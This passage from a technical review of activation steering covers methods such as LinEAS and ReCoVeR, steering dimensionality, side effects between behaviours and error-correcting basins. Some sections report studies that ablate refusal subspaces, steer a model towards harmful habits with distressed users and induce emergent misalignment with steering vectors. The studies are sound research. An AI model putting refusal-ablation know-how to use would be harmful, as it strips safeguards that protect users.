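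SAEs have since scored better on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's reference score. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features or labels. The procedure needs labelled data, as the difference of means does, so the result does not show that SAEs steer well without supervision.

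### LinEAS: matching activations across layers

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which trains an edit without target responses. Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS gives each coordinate its own slope and offset, but it trains the maps at all layers together, whereas Linear-AcT uses a formula to fit them one layer at a time.

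The training data are two unpaired sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. The method runs the toxic texts through the edited model and the non-toxic texts through the original one. For each coordinate at each layer, it pairs the two sets of values by rank, as Linear-AcT does, and averages the squared differences. For example, edited values of 1, 5 and 3 and target values of 4, 2 and 9 become the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 9), with a loss of (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. Gradient descent reduces the sum of these losses over all coordinates and layers. Because the loss covers every layer, the training can avoid edits at early layers that increase the loss at later ones.

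Rodríguez and colleagues trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies to prompts designed to provoke them, with MMLU accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.4 (53.0) | 18.6 (48.3) | 25.2 (74.3) |
| ReFT | 11.2 (49.0) | 10.4 (35.6) | 20.4 (70.4) |
| Linear-AcT | 7.8 (52.4) | 11.1 (47.7) | 16.0 (73.6) |
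| LinEAS | 4.0 (52.2) | 12.1 (48.1) | 15.4 (73.6) |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5 (52.6) | 5.1 (47.8) | 6.6 (74.1) |

LinEAS clearly beat Linear-AcT only in Gemma. In the other two models, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Joint training may not explain all of the gain in Gemma, because Rodríguez and colleagues chose the best type of layer for each method, and LinEAS had twice as many parameters there. ReFT reduced toxicity less in two of the models and damaged general knowledge in all three. It may have had too little data, since 32 sentences are few examples for learning how a model should write.

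The reinforcement learning baseline had an unfair advantage because its reward came from the same classifier that scored the test. LinEAS matched or beat this baseline in two models on a milder set of prompts, but not on this set. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 5,940 for reinforcement learning.

Joint training also allows a penalty that pushes slopes towards 1 and offsets towards 0, so most coordinates stay unedited. In Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity about as much as editing all of them, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

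LinEAS showed its clearest advantage when Rodríguez and colleagues applied two separately trained maps in succession, such as one for "elephant" and one for "football". Both concepts appeared in 19% of outputs with LinEAS and its sparsity penalty, compared with 1.3% with Linear-AcT and 17% with a prompt. For single concepts, Linear-AcT did better, at 82% against 73% for LinEAS without the penalty.

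### ReCoVeR: learning a correction to a fixed vector

Gradient descent can also refine a vector that already works. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* does this for language confusion, in which a model answers in a language the user did not ask for.

The method first averages a model's activations on translations of the same texts, taken from a corpus of 200 languages. It subtracts the average over all languages from the average for each one, which leaves a vector r for each language and layer. The trained version adds the two parts mentioned earlier, a fixed vector and a low-rank function:

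h' = h + αv + M₁h + M₂r_target + M₃r_source

Here v is r_target − βr_source scaled to length 1, α is its strength, β reduces the weight of the source language, and the three M blocks come from one trained low-rank matrix. For a given pair of languages, only h and M₁h vary, so each pair has its own constant shift, while all pairs share the same activation-dependent part, M₁h. The trained function starts at zero, so training begins from the fixed vector and learns only a correction to it.

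The training data were 4,400 pairs of prompts and responses, machine-translated into a mixture of 18 languages. Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese were left out to test whether the correction also works for languages not seen in training. The evaluation covered three benchmarks and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. ReCoVeR reduced language confusion both when the reply should be in the prompt's language and when it should be in a different one. It also largely preserved answer accuracy, which an earlier steering method had reduced.

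### What each training objective rewards

These methods differ in their training objectives as much as in their formulas. LoReFT maximises the likelihood of target text. This objective needs only examples of good output, but it trains the edit to reproduce everything about them, including length and style. It also doesn't penalise an edit for making unwanted text more likely.

Preference training addresses the second problem by comparing a better reply with a worse one. RePS, introduced in 2025, trains steering edits this way without a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the original model that some preference methods use as a baseline. Suppose a polite reply and a rude one both have an average log-probability of −2.0 per token, and consider two possible edits.

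| Edit | Polite reply | Rude reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both more likely | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Separates them | −1.8 | −2.5 | 0.7 |

Likelihood training on the polite reply favours the first edit, and preference training favours the second. But preference training can learn an irrelevant difference, such as length when the polite replies are always longer.

Distribution matching, as in LinEAS, needs neither pairs nor target responses. But its loss measures activations rather than output, so a close match does not guarantee the desired behaviour. The method will also transfer any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as topic.

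DAS has the most demanding data requirement, because the engineer must know what the model should output after each swap. In return, it uses only values that the model computed for another input. LoReFT replaces Rs with Wh + b, so it can write values the model would never produce into the subspace.

### Better scores without the model's own subspace

A learned edit can therefore work well without finding the directions that the model normally uses for a concept. *ReFT* suggests that its edits may create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones. In its memorisation experiments, a single learned vector could store a codebook with 256 entries, so an edit can add information as well as bring out what the model already represents.

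Even a successful swap can be misleading. Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates (x, y, z), and the model gives a positive answer when 3y + 2z is above zero. Ordinary activations are (1, 0, 1) for positive texts and (−1, 0, −1) for negative ones. Since y is always zero in ordinary text, the answer there depends only on z. The coordinate x correlates with sentiment but doesn't affect the answer.

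Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the negative activation to (0, 1, −1), for which 3y + 2z = 1, so the answer turns positive. The reverse swap gives (0, −1, 1) and a negative answer. Every swap succeeds, although the direction has no component along z, because its x component detects the sentiment and its y component changes the answer.

Several tests could expose this kind of false match:

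- **Ablation.** Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1). The sum is 0.5, so the answer stays positive and the direction is not necessary for the behaviour. Removing z would leave the sum at zero.
- **Comparison with ordinary activations.** The swap sets y to 1 or −1, values that never occur in ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem of interventions that produce unnatural activations.
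- **Swaps for LoReFT.** An engineer can take a trained R, discard W and b, and insert the natural coordinates of another input. If the edit works only with learned values, the subspace probably does not carry the concept in normal use.
- **Repeated training.** If runs from different starting points steer equally well but find subspaces with little overlap, at most one of them can be the model's only subspace for the concept. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs could share a confound in the data.

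Running DAS on an untrained network can show how much the search itself contributes to the accuracy. Geiger and colleagues did this with networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the swap accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because the search had many random mechanisms to choose from. This fits the earlier finding by Hsu and colleagues that random directions could steer well once their strengths were learned. The activations of large language models have thousands of dimensions, so a high score after training needs to be compared with the results of the same search on an untrained model or with those of random directions.

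Finally, a subspace may be real but represent something other than its label. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, they found a subspace where swapping the contents between inputs transferred the relation between the two words with 100% accuracy. But when they searched inside it, they found smaller subspaces for the individual words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same test did no better than chance, so that network did represent equality itself.

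## How many dimensions control requires

LoReFT used rank 4 for instruction following, chosen by a search, CCS uses 32 dimensions by default, and the conceptor for sentiment had a soft count of nearly 200 dimensions. These numbers are not comparable, because a count can cover the dimensions in which activations vary, those needed to detect a concept, or those needed to change the model's behaviour.

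A toy model shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever either of two coordinates, a and b, is above 0.5. Harmful requests give (a, b) = (2, 0), requests that come with an instruction to refuse give (0, 2), and ordinary requests give (0, 0). A third coordinate varies with prompt length, from −5 to 5.

The activations vary in three dimensions, and length accounts for most of the variance. Detecting refusal takes one dimension, because the sum a + b is 2 for every request that the model refuses and 0 for the rest. Causing refusal also takes one, since adding 2 to a is enough. Preventing refusal takes two, because ablating the direction of a + b turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), where a is still above 0.5 and the model still refuses. Only an edit that removes both coordinates prevents refusal of both kinds of request.

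### A definition of steering dimensionality

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a definition for the number of dimensions that control requires. Let S(k) be the share of replies in which an edit in a k-dimensional subspace has the intended effect and the reply stays coherent. There is one such score for addition, which should produce the behaviour, and one for ablation, which should suppress it. The behaviour has steering dimensionality t if both scores satisfy

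S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Control therefore improves up to dimension t and then levels off. The plateau must also be high, because an edit that never works produces a flat curve too. The definition doesn't specify how high or how flat the curve must be.

Ablation is the more informative half of the test, because ablating one direction cannot be equivalent to ablating five. Adding several directions with fixed coefficients is equivalent to adding one vector, so the addition curve shows only how many directions a method such as PCA must supply before their span contains a good steering direction.

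The curve for addition also depends on the search. The first k + 1 directions from PCA or SVD include the first k, and a complete search can set the extra coefficient to zero, so it can't do worse on its own validation data as k grows. But complete searches soon become impractical. With nine possible strengths per direction, one layer has 9 settings at k = 1 and 59,049 at k = 5.

### One dimension for one kind of refusal

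Wang and colleagues measured refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, two small models from 2024. They built subspaces with PCA, SVD and K-means, which sorts the activation differences into k clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions. They tried k = 1, 2, 3 and 5.

One dimension was enough to control refusal triggered by safety training in both models, and further dimensions added little. Directions from different methods gave comparable control, so more than one direction works. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when a prompt tells the model to decline everything, and the subspaces for safety-triggered refusal did little to suppress it.

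The positive result is stronger than the negative one because a single working direction proves that one dimension is enough, whereas five directions may fail only because they were poorly chosen. These five were chosen by variance or clustering rather than by their effect on the output, so a subspace learned by gradient descent might control general refusal with fewer dimensions. The contrasts for the two kinds of refusal were also built differently, which could account for part of the gap.

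For general refusal in Llama, using K-means, the score for addition levelled off at about three dimensions, while ablation was ineffective at every k. The toy model above behaves similarly, because one coordinate is enough to cause refusal but not to prevent it.

### When lost coherence looks like lost control

In Qwen, ablation changed general refusal, but at k = 3 and k = 5 it also made replies less coherent. The score fell because it counts only coherent replies.

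Suppose that ablating two dimensions removes a behaviour, such as refusal, from 70% of replies and leaves 95% of replies coherent, while ablating five removes it from 90% and leaves 60% coherent. If the two outcomes are independent, about 67% of replies are both coherent and free of the behaviour after ablating two dimensions, compared with 54% after ablating five. By this measure, control seems to peak at two dimensions, although ablating five removes the behaviour more often. A score that ignored coherence would be worse, because it would count gibberish without a refusal as a success.

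*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* contains an extreme case, in which strength varies instead of k. The share of replies that were both harmful and coherent peaked at 37% at a moderate strength and fell to zero at the highest, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent. The share fell to zero because the edit had made the text incoherent, not because it had made the model safe again.

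Reporting the two rates separately avoids this confusion. A control edit can then help explain the damage. If ablating k unrelated directions with the same total variance harms coherence just as much, the damage probably comes from the amount of activation removed rather than from any special entanglement between the concept's directions and fluency.

### When one vector is enough

A single vector can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson and colleagues studied this problem with 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They found two properties of the difference vectors that help predict how well a single vector will work, and an engineer can compute both before steering.

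Alignment, A, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of difference vectors at a layer, measured at the last token of the prompt. Layers with high alignment were much more likely to contain an effective vector. Granularity is γ / A, where γ is the average similarity between pairs that share a question.

Suppose there are two questions with two difference vectors each. Both vectors point along (1, 0) for one question and along (0, 1) for the other. Pairs that share a question have a similarity of 1, so γ = 1. Only two of the six pairs share a question, and the other four have a similarity of 0, so A = 1/3 and the granularity is 3. If all four vectors pointed the same way, the granularity would be 1.

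The values in the three models ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, so the direction always rotated much less than in this example. Granularity tended to be high for specific concepts, such as filling replies with numbers, and low for broad ones, such as a professional tone. The broad concepts also tended to be easier to steer.

The time a search takes depends on how many layers and strengths it tries. Each trial generated and scored 100 replies, which took about four and a half minutes with the Gemma models. On average, a search over all layers needed 13.7 trials to come within 5% of its own best result. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average to 8.2 trials, which at that speed shortens the search from about an hour to 37 minutes. The best score hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in one case by 10.8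 points out of 100.

A quick search can still fail to find a good vector. The score is the arithmetic mean of a concept rating and a coherence rating, so a fluent reply without the concept gets about 50. The best vector for "evil" in Llama-3.3-70B scored 59.9, only about 10 points higher. Single vectors did much better in Gemma-3-27B, where the best one beat the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts and was never more than 6 points behind. This comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the search selected them on the same questions used to score them.

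Extra dimensions would not fix some failures. For a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-3-27B, a few very long difference vectors dominated the mean, and scaling every difference vector to length 1 raised the score by 6.5 points. For hallucination in Gemma-2-2B, leaving out prompt pairs that were inconsistent with the rest raised the score by 3.2 points.

Rotation between questions is harder to remove. Robertson and colleagues attribute 42% of the variance in direction to the question alone. When they steered eight concepts using the direction that explains most of this variation, the score fell by 18.8 points on average. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary steering vector, with a cosine similarity between 0.04 and 0.12, because it described how the questions differed rather than what they shared.

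They tested only that direction, never an edit with more than one dimension. Their results therefore show which concepts are most worth trying an input-dependent edit on, but not whether such an edit would work.

### What survives as the rank falls

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, varied the rank over a much wider range. They steered a model towards several harmful habits at once in conversations with distressed users, such as downplaying their distress, using one vector per habit. To limit the damage to coherence, they projected each vector onto the leading SVD directions of the model's activations on 500 prompts, where the rank is the number of directions kept.

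The table shows the average rating of the habits in Llama-3.1-8B, with coherence in parentheses. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the unedited model scored 15.2 (90.2).

| Rank | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 (89.3) | 13.2 (88.0) |
| 8 | 11.4 (89.5) | 17.5 (83.0) |
| 16 | 14.1 (89.0) | 26.9 (73.3) |
| 32 | 15.0 (89.6) | 33.5 (72.7) |
| 64 | 18.8 (89.2) | 42.9 (59.9) |
| 128 | 25.8 (86.2) | 47.5 (45.6) |
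| 256 | 31.0 (83.5) | 46.9 (31.3) |
| No projection | 42.5 (4.8) | 9.7 (0.0) |

Low ranks preserved coherence but lost the habits, while the unprojected vectors destroyed coherence. Small differences in score mean little here, because in eight further runs at strength zero, where the edit does nothing, the habits scored between 10.6 and 11.4, about 4 points below the official baseline.

Projection also shortens a vector, so low-rank edits are partly just weaker edits. Comparing settings with similar coherence reduces this problem. With coherence between 69 and 73, ranks 8, 16, 32 and 128 gave habit scores of 22.6, 26.9, 33.5 and 43.6, so extra strength could not fully make up for a low rank. The unprojected vectors cannot be compared this way because even the lowest strength tested made the text incoherent. A weaker unprojected vector might have done as well as the projected ones.

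The useful ranks differed between models. In Qwen3-14B, ranks 4 and 8 never raised the habits above the baseline. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 8 reached 34.0, not far below rank 64, which reached 40.2 with slightly lower coherence. Chia and colleagues chose settings that no other setting beat on both habit strength and coherence, and these had ranks between 32 and 256.

Each habit still has one vector. The rank of 256 is the number of directions, taken in order of decreasing variance, that the projection must include to reconstruct that vector, not the number of dimensions needed to control the habit. If a vector lay exactly along the 100th direction, the projection would delete it at rank 99 and preserve it at rank 100, although control would need only one dimension.

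The same distinction applies to the low-rank vectors in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. The paper found that a steering vector can reproduce the effect, then rebuilt the vector from k principal directions. It measured the share of 313 test prompts that received a harmful, coherent reply.

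| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% |

The rebuilt vector's effect levelled off at about ten dimensions, but remained well below that of the original vector. The paper gives two figures for the original, 23.3% and 33.6%, under what appear to be the same settings, so the rebuilt vector retained between 40% and 58% of the effect. The evidence for the plateau also comes from two values of k whose results differ by a single reply.

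The original steering vector is a single fixed vector, so one direction is enough to produce its whole effect. The experiment shows that the leading principal directions are an inefficient way to rebuild that vector. Centring may explain why the first principal direction alone (k = 1) had no effect.

### Choosing k

Explained variance alone is a poor guide to k. High-variance directions may have nothing to do with the concept, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. The better approach is to choose k by steering with it:

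1. Split the prompts into three sets: one to estimate the subspace, one to choose the settings and one to measure the final result.
2. Search properly at k = 1, over layers as well as strengths, after scaling the differences and checking for outlying pairs.
3. Try larger values, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the kind of edit that will be used in practice. Give k = 1 as many trials as the largest k, so that a bigger search does not look like a better subspace.
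4. Record control and fluency separately, then count the replies that pass on both.
5. Take the smallest k whose result is within one standard error of the best, and confirm it on the third set of prompts.

The invented results below are for ablation on 400 prompts.

| k | Variance explained | Behaviour gone | Behaviour gone and reply fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 70% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 74% |
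| 4 | 64% | 88% | 78% |
| 8 | 77% | 93% | 79% |
| 16 | 90% | 97% | 71% |

Choosing k to capture 90% of the variance would give k = 16, as would choosing it by control without considering fluency. The best result in the last column is 79%, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the procedure selects k = 4.

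## Interference between behaviours and limits of linear maps

The procedure for choosing k tests one behaviour and the fluency of the text. An edit can do well on both and still change other behaviours, because the model may use the same subspace for them. MidSteer preserved four unrelated concepts in one model, but side effects are common in broader tests.

### Overlap between two subspaces

The average squared cosine of the principal angles, used earlier to compare bootstrap draws, can also measure the overlap between the subspaces of two behaviours. Suppose politeness occupies the xy-plane and formality the xz-plane. The planes share the x axis, and their overlap is 0.5. If activations vary equally in every direction of the formality plane, ablating the politeness plane removes half of that variation.

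The effect on behaviour also depends on which dimensions the model uses. Suppose the model writes politely when y is above 1 and formally when x + z is above 1, and the activation is (2, 2, 0). Ablating the politeness plane gives (0, 0, 0), and the reply is neither polite nor formal. Ablating the formality plane gives (0, 2, 0), and the reply is still polite. Only the first ablation has a side effect, even though the overlap is 0.5 in both directions.

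Adding a steering vector also affects other behaviours. If two steering vectors have length 1, adding 5 units of one moves the activation along the other by 5 times their cosine similarity. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) collects these cosines in a matrix G, so that strengths w produce movements Gw. At one layer, *ORBIT* found a cosine of 0.46 between its vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert. Adding 5 units of both vectors therefore moves the activation 7.3 units along each vector in the casual and empathetic pair, but only 2.75 in the concise and expert pair. To get 5 units of movement along each vector, an engineer can solve for the strengths, which are 3.4 for both vectors in the first pair and 9.1 for both in the second. This controls the movement along each vector, but not necessarily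 the behaviour.

### Ablating one kind of refusal changes the others

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test used five categories of request that models often refuse, such as those for deceptive, sexual or copyrighted material. They presented each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each category, they centred the activation differences and used SVD to find a plane (k = 2).

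Sharma and colleagues measured behaviour by the decision margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". They pooled the differences from all categories and took the two principal directions that correlated most with this margin. These directions span what they call the decision subspace. The categories' planes looked very similar at first because they all contained part of this subspace, so the researchers removed it before computing the overlap. They then ablated each category's original plane, including the decision-related part, and measured how the margin changed for every category.

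| Model | Average overlap | Change in own category | Change in other categories | Change with a random plane | Correlation of overlap and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 0.21 |

A change of 4 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of refusal by about 55. Ablating one category's plane changed the margin in the other categories more than 90% as much as in its own. Ablating fewer dimensions was more selective but had a weaker effect. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, ablating one dimension changed the margin by 2.1 in the same category and 1.2 in the others. With two dimensions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the third dimension increased the side effects without strengthening the intended effect.

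Overlap predicted the size of these effects poorly. Based on the correlations in the table, it accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variance. Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B did not follow the pattern.

### What closeness to the decision adds

Overlap also cannot explain why the effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the plane for deceptive requests strongly changed the margin for harmful and sexual requests, but ablating the planes for harmful and sexual requests had little effect on the margin for deceptive ones.

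Sharma and colleagues found that ablating a plane tended to affect other categories more when the plane was at a smaller angle to the decision subspace. Strong effects occurred mainly when the two categories overlapped and the ablated plane was also close to the decision subspace. Overlap predicted little when the plane was far from that subspace. This would explain the asymmetry, since two categories can overlap while only one of them is close to the decision subspace.

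These are associations, and the experiment's design produces part of them. The decision subspace consists of directions that correlate with the margin, which is also the outcome. The ablated planes still contained their decision-related part, so ablating a plane near the decision subspace removed more of a signal that all five categories share. The overlap score leaves out the decision-related part, which may be one reason it predicts so poorly. To test for a cause, an engineer could split a plane into its decision-related part and the rest, and ablate each separately.

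The results for the larger models are also inconsistent. In one analysis, larger angles are associated with stronger effects, the opposite of the main finding, while in another the effects are again strongest at high overlap and small angles. Because all five categories involve the same choice between refusing and complying, some interference between them is expected. Sharma and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for jailbreaks and sycophancy.

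### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that have less in common, such as empathy, thoroughness and the use of analogies. They made difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and steered each model with the roughly 50 vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. A judge model rated the replies on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

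Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

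Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict side effects between pairs of behaviours that affect each other unequally. The best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusal, so a low cosine is not evidence that a steering vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues obtained better forecasts by using different directions for steering and detection. They fitted a matrix W by ridge regression to predict the activation four or five layers after the steering layer, and trained a linear probe rⱼ to detect each behaviour there. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is rⱼᵀWvᵢ. For example, let W = I, and take these directions:

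| Behaviour | Steering vector v | Probe r |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering A raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5, although the steering vectors are perpendicular.

Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method predicted the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It ranked the side effects less accurately, with average correlations between 0.27 and 0.39. Using the activation change measured during steering instead of W's prediction improved the results only modestly, so the linear approximation of these few layers was not the main source of error. Ong and colleagues attribute most of the error to the probes.

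### Perpendicular vectors, dependent behaviours

Making steering vectors perpendicular would remove interference if overlap were its only cause. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this by comparing the original vectors for the Big Five personality traits with five modified sets in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. The strictest symmetric method turns all the vectors together, changing them as little as possible to make them perpendicular. If two vectors are 53° apart, it turns each outwards by about 18°. A greedy method would keep the first vector and turn the second by 37°, so its result depends on the order of the vectors.

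The table shows the difference in a judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, between replies steered towards a trait and replies steered away from it. The values are averages over the five traits. "Other trait" means the unintended trait that changed most.

| Vectors | Llama, intended trait | Llama, other trait | Ministral, intended trait | Ministral, other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
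| Partly orthogonal | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fully orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Making the vectors fully orthogonal reduced the largest side effects only slightly and made the text less fluent. Fluency when steering towards extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8, though the 4.9 comes from an earlier paper. The ratings may exaggerate the dependence between traits, because a judge that rates a reply as anxious may also rate it as less agreeable.

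The greedy method reversed two traits in Llama, so steering towards extraversion made the model more introverted. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors. But their diagnostics show that at least one vector was exactly opposite to the original, which suggests that the matrix routine gave it an arbitrary sign.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found the same persistence in a different setting. It subtracted the direction of an untargeted behaviour from the steering vector at every layer, yet steering still induced that behaviour at rates of up to 80%.

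Some behaviours are easier to separate. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) built one family of steering vectors from task instructions and another from a model's own choices. Removing each family's span from the other left 92% of the vectors' effect on behaviour. The overlap between directions also depends on the extraction method. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found a cosine of −0.55 between the agreeableness and neuroticism directions, while *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between trait directions fitted by regression.

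In other cases, the problem is the data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but its training data contained almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic, and a more flexible map would not supply them.

Removing interference does not always require a nonlinear edit. In the example with behaviours A and B, steering along (2, −1) raises A by 2.5. It leaves B unchanged because the direction is perpendicular to B's probe, rather than to B's steering vector. If the probe measures B inaccurately, steering may still change B. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) uses another linear remedy, training each vector on activations shifted by the earlier vectors. Without this step, the method succeeded much less often at setting several traits together.

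### When inputs need different shifts

A steering vector can also be unreliable for the behaviour it targets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined which geometric properties predict reliability, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Seven training prompt formats produced vectors with different directions but similar performance, so changing the format did not solve the problem.

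The thesis concludes that a single direction is too simple for behaviours with nonlinear representations. But low agreement can also come from noisy pairs, or from shifts that vary linearly with the activation. In the example below, x is one coordinate of the activation and the other columns give the ideal shift along the steering vector.

| x | Ideal shift, case 1 | Ideal shift, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
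| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The average shift is 2 in both cases. In case 1, an affine edit can produce the right shift for every input by adding 2 + x. In case 2, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so an affine edit does no better than a fixed vector. Only a nonlinear function such as 3x² fits.

An engineer can distinguish the cases by predicting new difference vectors from the activations, first with ridge regression and then with a small neural network. If neither predicts better than the mean, the variation may be noise, or the predictors may have had too little data.

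### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some of this unreliability is unavoidable. For a given input, they define an axis from the current activation to one that fluently expresses the concept. A general steering vector usually points partly off this axis. They summarise the off-axis part in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and propose that some sectors of the plane help the concept appear while others suppress it.

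According to the hypothesis, the difference between the two activations determines the plane but not the helpful sectors, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. With the directions from the earlier SAE example, for instance, the vector (3, 4) can be written as either 5 times (0.6, 0.8) or 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1).

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the off-axis part of a steering vector, the concept needed a higher strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. They also compared pairs of inputs for the same concept and found that inputs with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034).

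The trade-off between expression and coherence is useful to know but weak evidence for the full hypothesis, because any vector splits into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it, whether or not sectors exist. Unpredictable sectors could explain the near-zero correlation, but so could noisy judgements or nonlinear effects in later layers.

An affine map could remove much of the off-axis part if each input's axis were a linear function of its activation. The experiment does not show whether this is the case, because Gao and colleagues computed each axis from a version of the prompt that already asked for the concept. Their proof that the sectors are unpredictable applies only to predictions from the difference vector and the steering vector. An input-dependent edit can also depend on the activation, so the proof does not rule out an affine or nonlinear map that finds a helpful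 sector.

### Basins that absorb or amplify an edit

The effect of even a well-chosen edit depends on how the later layers process it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that these layers pull activations towards regions called basins. A small edit that stays inside a basin fades, while one that crosses a boundary can change the output sharply.

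The basins were found by moving activations around a circle while keeping their length constant, running each point through several layers and measuring how quickly the output changed. The layers compress differences where the output changes slowly and amplify them where it changes quickly. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pairs of natural activations usually lay in separate basins, where the output changed slowly, with a region of fast change between them. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally shared one basin. An affine map such as MiMiC, which matches only the mean and covariance, may therefore not put activations where natural ones lie.

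In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant replies fell into different basins. Moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. This was an illustration rather than a large test.

In a larger comparison, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, keeping the direction fixed and choosing the strength in four ways. The table shows the model's most likely next token at 10,000 positions in web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language.

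| Steering strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of means | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Strength that reaches the bottom of the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each input, chosen from the output | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning a fixed strength achieved about 71% of the possible reduction in non-Chinese tokens, and the basin method achieved 82%. The basin method's advantage was smaller on Wikipedia text, where the tuning data also came from (10.6% non-Chinese tokens, against 11.2% with the tuned fixed strength).

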